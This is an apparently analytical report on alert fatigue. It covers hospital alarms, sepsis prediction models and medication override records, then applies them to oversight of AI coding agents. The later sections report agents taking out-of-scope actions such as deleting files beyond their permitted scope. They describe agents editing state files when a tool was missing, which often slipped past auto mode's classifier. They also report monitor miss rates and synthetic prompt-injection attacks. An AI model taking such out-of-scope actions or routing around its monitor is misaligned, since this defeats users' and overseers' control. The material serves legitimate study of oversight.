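Evidence from an adult surgical ward also suggests that distrust is not the only cause of slow responses. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) describes a study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues in which nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. Response time was not associated with how many of the alarms were false. If nurses were slow because they had stopped believing the alarms, they should have responded more slowly when more of the alarms were false. A simpler possibility is that patients with many alarms keep nurses busy.

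Bonafide's group published a larger study in 2017, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video from one ward. This time the group had enough data to model several risk factors at once, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the study took place. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Nurses responded to those 50 alarms in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay, and the delays endangered none of the children.

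The nurses were apparently good at telling which alarms could wait, so their median response time of ten minutes is less worrying than the response log alone would suggest. HealthDay reports that they took a median of 12 minutes when family members were with the child and six when no family was present, which makes sense if they counted on relatives to call for help. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* notes that they were also faster if they had earlier answered an alarm that needed intervention. Tiredness or learning on the job could explain why responses slowed with each hour of the shift and why nurses in their first year were quicker than their colleagues. Fifty actionable alarms are too few to rule out occasional disasters, because even if none of them led to harm through delay, the true share could still be as high as about 6%.

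Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found similar selectivity in a Dutch unit for newborns, where they recorded nearly 6,000 critical alarms from ten infants. When the nurse was outside the room, a nurse came in within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm lasted, and were about 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen. Nurses came sooner to unstable infants than to those with chronic illness. Half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within ten seconds, before most nurses could have arrived. In a questionnaire, nurses said they looked at their handheld devices at once and considered the infant's background before deciding whether to go.

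### What happened when hospitals reduced their alarms

Hospitals usually reduce alarms by widening the limits, so that a vital sign must stray further before the monitor triggers, or by adding a delay, so that it must stay outside the limits for longer. Both changes make the trigger criteria less strict. Paine and colleagues reviewed eight studies of programmes to reduce alarms, most of which changed several things at once.

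| Setting | Changes | Alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery room (randomised trial) | Oxygen limit lowered from 90% to 85% | 61% fewer | True low oxygen for over a minute rose from 2% to 6% |
| Adult ward | Wider limits and delays, with oxygen monitoring for everyone | 4 per patient per day afterwards | Rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
| Cardiac unit | Wider limits, new alarm priorities | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
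| Children's ward | Wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes, earlier end to monitoring | Fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed deteriorations |
| Step-down unit | Wider limits, new alarm priorities | 43% fewer high-priority alarms | Not reported |

Alarms clearly fell, but it is harder to establish whether patients were as safe afterwards. Only five of the eight studies measured safety, and each took place in a single hospital, where serious events are rare. The adult ward had fewer rescues after widening its alarm limits, which is encouraging, but it also began monitoring every patient's oxygen, and that alone could explain the drop.

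The recovery-room trial is the clearest warning against treating fewer alarms as an improvement, because it changed only the alarm limit and assigned patients at random. With the limit at 85%, alarms fell by 61%, but more patients stayed short of oxygen for over a minute, presumably because staff learned later that their oxygen was falling. The researchers reanalysed their data and found that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms, but would also have postponed the detection of sudden, severe drops.

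How long an alarm should wait before sounding depends on how quickly the condition becomes dangerous. Drew and colleagues calculated that a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms, nearly all of which needed no treatment. They excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each of 334 episodes. A 30-second delay would have removed still more alarms, but all 12 episodes that lasted that long were life-threatening, so they considered that delay too extreme.

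Hospitals often use old logs to estimate the benefit of new alarm settings. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* calculates that lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% might remove 30% of oxygen alarms, and that also adding a ten-second delay might remove 55%. The paper calls these figures hypothetical maximums because its data do not show which patients' oxygen would have fallen below 88% anyway. An alarm that stopped without anyone silencing it may still have been needed. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that 67% of its lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without being silenced, but the archive did not record whether the infant had recovered alone or a nurse had turned up the oxygen.

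Newer work has not resolved much of this uncertainty. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measured patient outcomes. In one study, changing heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15% cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43%. In another, alarms became more frequent after nurses fitted the limits to each patient. That need not be a failure, since a limit that suits a particular patient may be tighter than the default. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) also found little direct evidence about whether staff still noticed deteriorating patients or whether improvements lasted. An earlier pilot, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues,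 2016), found that new default settings and a training session were not enough to improve alarm fatigue among staff.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

The early COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients at many hospitals within weeks, while an alerting model was running. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, built into a widely used medical records system, scores each patient's risk of it. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) applied the same threshold to the model's scores at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the results by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

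| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the weeks beginning 21 days before and 21 days after, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the number of patients fell by 35%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

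Cancelled surgery can explain only part of the increase. Hospitals postponed operations, and the people who stayed at home were mostly healthier than those who remained, so the same number of alerts came from fewer patients. This accounts well for the first week after day 0, when the share rose although the number of alerts hardly changed. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, less than half of the way from 9% to 21%. Something else must have added the other 410 alerts a day.

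The patients may have been sicker. More than a quarter of the people in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so a good model should have raised more alerts. COVID-19 may also have increased the false positive rate. Hospitals had used the model before the disease existed, and a viral illness with fever and fast breathing could resemble the infections it was meant to detect.

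The mixture equation shows how much these explanations differ. Suppose, using invented figures, that 3% of patients on an ordinary day had sepsis and that the model flagged 60% of them. To reach the observed alert rate of 9.4%, the model must also have flagged 7.8% of the patients without sepsis. Two extreme explanations could then account for the later rate of 20.5%.

| | Patients with sepsis | False positive rate | Alerts per day | Correct alerts | Precision |
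|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3% | 7.8% | 953 | 183 | 19% |
| After, if only the patients changed | 24% | 7.8% | 1,363 | 971 | 71% |
| After, if only the model's errors changed | 3% | 19.3% | 1,363 | 119 | 9% |

In the first case the alerts had become far more trustworthy, so pausing them would have removed a warning just when patients needed it, while in the second they had become nearly worthless. The truth was probably somewhere in between, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their alert counts are consistent with both cases. Doctors could have distinguished a precision of 71% from one of 9% by reviewing as few as a hundred alerts from the later weeks.

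Such a review would not have fully settled whether to pause the alerts. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had built their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for a patient with a virus. Accurate alerts can also disrupt the work of overstretched staff. An operator may therefore have good reason to stop a monitor without knowing whether it has become less accurate.

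### A sepsis model whose errors depend on the patients

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on the same 0-to-100 scale. In the table, AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is calculated from the others with the mixture equation.

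| Site | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | False positive rate | Precision | Visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | about 19% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | about 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | about 8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | about 5% |

The model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without at the two sites with higher sepsis rates. Both are specialist centres with complicated patients, and more of their sepsis began after admission, which earlier research had found harder to predict. Four sites are too few to separate the effects of these differences, and the pattern is not exact, since Oregon had the highest sepsis rate but not the lowest AUROC. The sites' order by precision differs from their order by either sepsis rate or AUROC. Oregon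 had the highest precision despite its middling AUROC, because more of its patients had sepsis.

The measured accuracy may be somewhat too high. The study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders, which helps the case count as sepsis and the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed since the hospitals introduced the new version.

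Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided that problem by testing the model with its scores hidden from staff. They covered 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. Counted by stay, 14.5% of alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for each true one. But the model issues a new score every 15 minutes, and when they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

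Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a common way to reduce the number of alerts, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. In the hour-by-hour analysis, this lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They think this is because patients who later developed sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the muting then silenced the correct one.

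The results by age show the effect of case mix at one hospital system with one threshold. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). The model wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis and under 1% of the younger ones. These figures imply that it flagged about 35% of all older patients and 1% of all younger ones. If a hospital began admitting more elderly people, its alert rate would rise much faster than its sepsis rate.

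An analyst who assumed that the model's error rates were fixed could badly misread such a rise. Across all ages, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 12.4% of other patients. With those averages, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimated sepsis rate of 45% for the older group, more than six times the true rate, and an impossible minus 23% for the younger group.

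## Override and approval records

When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, hospital software often warns the doctor, who can change the order or override the warning. Doctors override most of these warnings; *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49% to 96%. Such rates could mean that the alerts are mostly wrong, or that doctors have stopped reading them.

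### What a 90% override rate can mean

Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts and people override 900 of them. At least three situations would produce that log.

| Monitor and reviewers | Correct alerts | Correct alerts heeded | False alerts heeded | Overrides | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% precision, careful reviewers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 100% |
| 10% precision, reviewers heed one alert in ten at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 900 | 90% |
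| 50% precision, reviewers heed one alert in ten at random | 500 | 50 | 50 | 900 | 50% |

A 90% override rate can come from careful reviewers who have a poor monitor and make no mistakes, or from careless reviewers who have a much better monitor and let through 450 real dangers.

In the middle row, an expert who audited only the overrides would find 90% of them justified, although the reviewers ignored 90 of the 100 correct alerts. When most alerts are false, even careless reviewers will be right in most of their overrides. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, an auditor needs the reviewers' own catch rate, which is the share of correct alerts they heeded.

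### Expert reviews of medication overrides

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians also checked patients' charts to judge whether each override was appropriate. The share they found appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

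The two figures don't move together. In the intensive care units of one Boston hospital, staff overrode 96.8% of dose alerts and 97.1% of kidney alerts, which warn that a drug or dose may be unsafe for a patient with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate but only 43.9% of the dose overrides. (The dose figure rests on just 41 overrides, though the gap is too wide to be chance.)

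The same hospital's history shows how misleading a rising override rate can be. It replaced its own alerting software with a commercial product in 2015, and Poly and colleagues include one study from before the change and one from after.

| Kidney alerts in intensive care | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own software, 2009–2011 | 74.4% | 27.0% |
| Commercial software, 2016–2017 | 97.1% | 87.5% |

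The change in the first column is more likely to have happened because the monitor got worse than because staff became complacent. If the overrides that the experts judged were typical, staff wrongly dismissed about 54% of all kidney alerts in the earlier period and about 12% in the later one. The commercial product raised alerts about electrolytes such as potassium, which the hospital had left out of its own software. These alerts made up half of the kidney overrides that the experts examined, and they were clinically insignificant.

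Some of the inappropriate overrides may have hurt people. In the later period, a possible or definite drug injury followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones. Nearly all of these injuries were possible rather than definite, and most were abnormal heart tracings, so the comparison is better evidence that the experts identified the riskier overrides than of how much harm the overrides caused.

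An individual's high override rate is also hard to interpret. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often. Even in this group, 68.2% of the 496 overrides were appropriate, but being wrong in nearly a third of cases would be unacceptable for a safety reviewer.

### Judging the alerts as well as the overrides

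Most of these studies examined only overridden alerts, so they cannot measure the reviewers' catch rate. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, judged both the alert and the response in 382 cases from an emergency department in Seoul. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Physicians overrode 355 alerts, and 340 of those overrides (96%) were justified.

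The monitor was mostly wrong, but the doctors were also less reliable than those figures suggest. They overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. At their overall override rate they would have overridden about 26, so they could tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones to some extent.

With only 28 relevant alerts, the true share that physicians miss could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. Park and colleagues also chose 20 medication alerts that physicians often overrode, which probably made the alerts look worse than average. Their raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the response was right. The studies in Poly's review reported much higher agreement, from 0.79 to 0.97.

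The Seoul study also found that the log counted many overrides as acceptances. It recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted because the physician had withdrawn the order, but in many cases the physician entered the same order again within 48 hours. The paper found that only 27 of the 382 alerts were not overridden, so at least 155 of the 182 "accepted" alerts were actually overridden. An earlier study by the same group, which used the log alone, put the override rate at 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in this study. A coding agent's log could be misleading in the same way if a user rejects a command and approves a nearly identical one a minute later.

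### Correct alerts at the wrong moment

Sometimes neither the alert nor the person is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system. One notified physicians that nobody had yet verified which medicines a new patient took at home. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. Often the alert was correct but physicians could not act on it yet, because they had opened the record before the pharmacist finished checking the list.

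Another alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time, which changed the precautions staff followed. The dashboards showed the increase, but Al Wahsh and colleagues had to interview staff to learn the cause.

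Slow trends are even harder to interpret, because there is no date to investigate. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere et al., 2018) describes two academic medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The alerts, the patients and the doctors could all have changed over those nine years. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers against relying on a single override rate or treating an override as a sign of inattention.

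### Overload or desensitisation in primary care

Ancker and colleagues compared two reasons people might pay less attention to alerts: habituation, which they call desensitisation, and cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much to process and can't pick out the alerts that matter. The remedy for overload is to send fewer uninformative alerts.

The study used records from January 2010 to June 2013 at a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians in the study received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for any factor to lower the rate further, so the reminders are more informative about what reduces acceptance.

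Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. Workload, measured by the number of patients or visits a clinician handled, did not seem to affect acceptance.

These are comparisons between clinicians. A clinician who averaged four reminders a visit accepted a smaller share than one who averaged three, perhaps 14% instead of 20%, but this does not mean that the fourth reminder in a visit was 30% less likely to be accepted than the third. The clinicians may also have differed in ways the study could adjust for only roughly, such as how complicated their patients were. Dismissals could also cause repeats, since a clinician who dismisses many reminders will see many repeats if dismissed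 reminders come back at the next visit.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked the monthly acceptance rates of reminders introduced during the study. If repetition made clinicians less attentive, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Six new reminders had enough data, from 46 clinicians. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed this pattern, and its acceptance probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the other three showed no clear trend.

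### A catheter alert and a clinical-trial alert

Two other studies did find a decline. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) examined a single alert at a hospital campus in Singapore. When a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time, the alert prompted the physician to order the catheter's removal or give a reason for keeping it. The hospital had built the alert itself, so the researchers could follow all 1,152 physicians from the first time they saw it.

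Physicians dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one, which is too fast to read the text. The average time they spent on the alert fell from 5.90 seconds at the first exposure to 2.43 seconds at the sixtieth.

Wang and colleagues gave each physician a habit score, H, that started at 0 and changed after every alert:

new H = H + α(a − H)

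Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.05, a physician who dismissed every alert would have a score of 0.40 after ten alerts and 0.95 after sixty. When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists.

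The score is a weighted average of past dismissals, so it would predict future dismissals whatever caused them. A physician whose patients clearly needed their catheters would get a high score without having formed any habit. Wang and colleagues adjusted for many features of the patients and the work, and described the result as an association. Faster responses are also ambiguous, because someone who has seen the same text sixty times doesn't need to read it again.

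The 91.2% dismissal rate also exaggerates how much physicians ignored, because a dismissed alert came back every time the physician opened the patient's record. A physician who dismissed an alert nine times while busy and dealt with it on the tenth would have a 90% dismissal rate despite having reviewed the catheter. Physicians acted on 5,813 alerts, an average of about three for each of the 1,874 patients. They may therefore have eventually considered most of the catheters.

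The other study concerned an alert that invited doctors to refer suitable patients to a clinical trial. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 doctors for 36 weeks and found a significant decline in responses. According to Ancker and colleagues, the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%. Habituation may explain some of the decline, but doctors may also have run out of patients they had not yet considered for the trial.

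### Reconciling the studies

The results conflict less than they seem to. The fall from 50% to 35% over 36 weeks in the clinical-trial study is about 4% a month. Ancker's estimates for the six reminders, read as monthly changes, ranged from a 17% rise to a 29% fall. A test that noisy could easily have missed such a gradual decline.

The starting points also differed. The New York clinicians already received about 350 reminders a month, so they may have been paying less attention to reminders long before a new one was added, a possibility that Ancker and colleagues acknowledge. The catheter alert looked different from the hospital's other alerts, so physicians paid more attention to it at first, and that attention had more room to decline. If habituation sets in within a few dozen exposures, much of it could also happen in the first month or two and hardly show on a monthly graph.

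Both studies do point to repeated reminders for the same patient. In New York, when a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, the chance of overriding later repeats was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% when the clinician had accepted it. Habit could explain the difference, but so could a patient who keeps refusing a vaccine, and it is often sensible to dismiss a reminder one has already dealt with.

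An operator should separate first alerts from repeats before interpreting an override rate. Suppose people override 50% of first alerts and 90% of repeats. If repeats grow from 20% to 50% of all alerts, the override rate rises from 58% to 70%, even though people are no more likely to override either kind of alert. AI agents can easily cause such a shift by retrying blocked actions.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

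The closest large-scale record for AI agents comes from Claude Code's permission prompts. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were approving prompts by reflex.

However, approving a prompt differs somewhat from overriding an alert. A medication alert appears because a rule flagged something suspicious, so a doctor who overrides it disagrees with the rule. In its default manual mode, Claude Code prompted for approval before running commands or changing files, whether or not anything looked wrong, so a user who approved a routine test run was not rejecting a warning.

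Careful review would therefore also produce a high approval rate. If 1 in 10,000 commands were harmful, as in the running example, a perfect reviewer concerned only with safety would approve 99.99% of all commands. Users rejected 3%, presumably often because the command was unhelpful rather than dangerous. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted for them to review.

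The rise from 93% to 97% means the rejection rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have begun to propose better commands. The mix of users and tasks probably changed too, since the product was growing quickly.

Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which fits the idea that people read plans and skim commands. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, because it sets out a whole approach before the work starts. They can reject it out of preference rather than concern about danger. To compare attention fairly, a researcher would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and in single commands.

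Many users had also approved commands in advance, which keeps those commands out of the record. According to Anthropic, among users who had written allow-rules by June 2026, 5% let any shell command run, and another 43% let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which gives it almost the same freedom. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

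These choices change the approval rate in ways that can be mistaken for a change in the user's standards or the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent proposes 800 routine commands, of which the user would approve 99%, and 200 unusual ones, of which the user would approve 85%. The approval rate is about 96%. If the user then writes a rule that lets 600 of the routine commands through, the rate on the remaining 400 prompts is 92%. The rate falls only because the easiest approvals have left the log. Allow-rules spread during 2026, which should have lowered the approval rate, so something else must have more than offset their effect.

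### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also stopped the agent mid-work more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

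Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A chart of interruptions alone would make the agent appear to get worse as its users gain experience.

The change in supervision could in principle account for the whole rise. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If sessions without approval grow from 20% to 40% of the total, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, even though neither the agent nor users' behaviour within each kind of session has changed. These rates are invented, and 21% seems high, so other causes probably contributed.

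Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each action. The groups may also contain different kinds of people. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February got there within five months. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

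The interruption rate is also a poor measure of danger because users interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted into categories, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%). An operator using interruptions as a safety signal would first have to separate corrections of harmful actions from the rest.

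Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session from August to December 2025. That drop alone could mean that the agent had improved or that staff had stopped watching closely. But the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes improvement the more plausible explanation. Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, so the success rate has errors of its own, but it does not depend on how often people chose to step in.

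## Published figures from monitors of AI agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates and trigger counts for the monitors that watch their coding agents. Both companies were measuring their own products, but they give enough detail to work out which conclusions some of the figures support.

### Auto mode's two stages

In Anthropic's auto mode, a fast first stage flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage reconsiders them. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of them (about 850), and the full pipeline wrongly flagged 0.4% (about 40). Both rates were measured on the same actions, so the roughly twentyfold difference comes from the monitor rather than the agent.

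The first stage alone missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, while the full pipeline missed 17%. If the operator in the running example used only the first stage, the monitor would catch about 93 harmful actions a week instead of 83, but false alarms would rise from 4,000 to about 85,000. That is roughly 7,800 more false alarms for each additional harmful action caught.

Both of the pipeline's error rates are uncertain by a wide margin. The false positive rate is based on about 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 actions, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.29% to 0.54%. In the running example, that means 2,900 to 5,400 false alarms a week, far more than the 83 catches. The 17% miss rate is based on 9 misses in 52 cases, and its interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

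The interval does not include the uncertainty from how Anthropic found the 52 cases. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests a modest effect of this kind, since the classifier blocked 96% of the dangerous commands that testers blocked and 88% of those they approved.

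Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own test, Auto-review, the model that reviews Codex's actions, approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. It refused the other 0.9%, more than twice auto mode's 0.4%. This difference doesn't show that Auto-review is stricter, because it sees only actions that would leave the sandbox, whereas auto mode's classifier checks shell commands more generally. Users may also have approved some actions that should have been refused.

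### Miss rates from 6% to 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 tasks with a clear aim but vague limits, such as cleaning up old files without being told which ones. Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions in these tasks, with an interval of 74% to 87%.

Part of the problem was that the classifier didn't check every action. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often achieved the same result by editing the file that recorded the system's state. The classifier did check the other 160 actions, but it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

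The overall catch rate is the share of harmful actions that reach the classifier multiplied by the share of those that it catches. The classifier caught 19% of all harmful actions and 30% of those that reached it, which implies that about 64% reached it. If the rest had reached it too, it would probably still have missed around 70% of the total. The gap in coverage also affects the trigger rate, because an agent that switched from shell commands to file edits could do the same damage with fewer triggers.

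In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything outside the targets the benchmark permits.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked | All actions blocked |
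|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 30 of 76 (39%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 22 of 84 (26%) |

None of the three monitors blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Claude Code's monitor had more than four times the trigger rate of Codex's, although a smaller share of Claude Code's actions were out of scope (32% compared with 42%). Ranking the three agents by trigger rate would have put the one with the smallest share of out-of-scope actions last.

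The monitors had little information about which actions were out of scope. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a range of tickets. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this limit. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so arguably the classifier should have blocked more of these actions. But if it had read vague requests more strictly, it would also have blocked more of the authorised actions, because the same requests covered both.

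Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, naming the permitted environment, owner and part of the software, and resubmitted the same recorded actions. The table compares the results with those from a new run on the original requests. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Monitor | Request | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked | Trigger rate | Precision |
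|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Original | 8 of 24 | 22 of 52 | 39% | 27% |
| Claude Code | With scope stated | 22 of 24 | 1 of 52 | 30% | 96% |
| Qwen Code | Original | 7 of 35 | 14 of 49 | 25% | 33% |
| Qwen Code | With scope stated | 28 of 35 | 1 of 49 | 35% | 97% |

Both monitors became far more accurate, but the trigger rate fell for one and rose for the other. The statements encode the same rules that the benchmark uses to label actions, so these results are close to the best case. When all three agents ran the tasks again with the scope stated from the start, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A company that taught its staff to write clearer requests could therefore change the base rate, the catch rate and the false positive rate at once.

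The choice of test cases also matters in Anthropic's own tests. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The table lists these results with the other miss rates for auto mode.

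| Harmful actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | 7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, before the changes | 12% |
| 52 dangerous actions from employees' sessions | 17% |
| 24 out-of-scope actions recorded by Yang and colleagues | 54% |
| Ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 81% |

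The classifier changed between some of these tests, but the cases differed much more. An operator using a catch rate in the mixture equation would have to decide which row's cases most resemble the harm their own agents do.

OpenAI's figures also depend on which cases are tested. Auto-review refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections (planted instructions) that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included other categories, such as destructive deletions, the figure fell to 90.2%. They explain that Auto-review mostly let the additional cases through because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions. The lower figure may therefore partly reflect how the test labelled minor harm.

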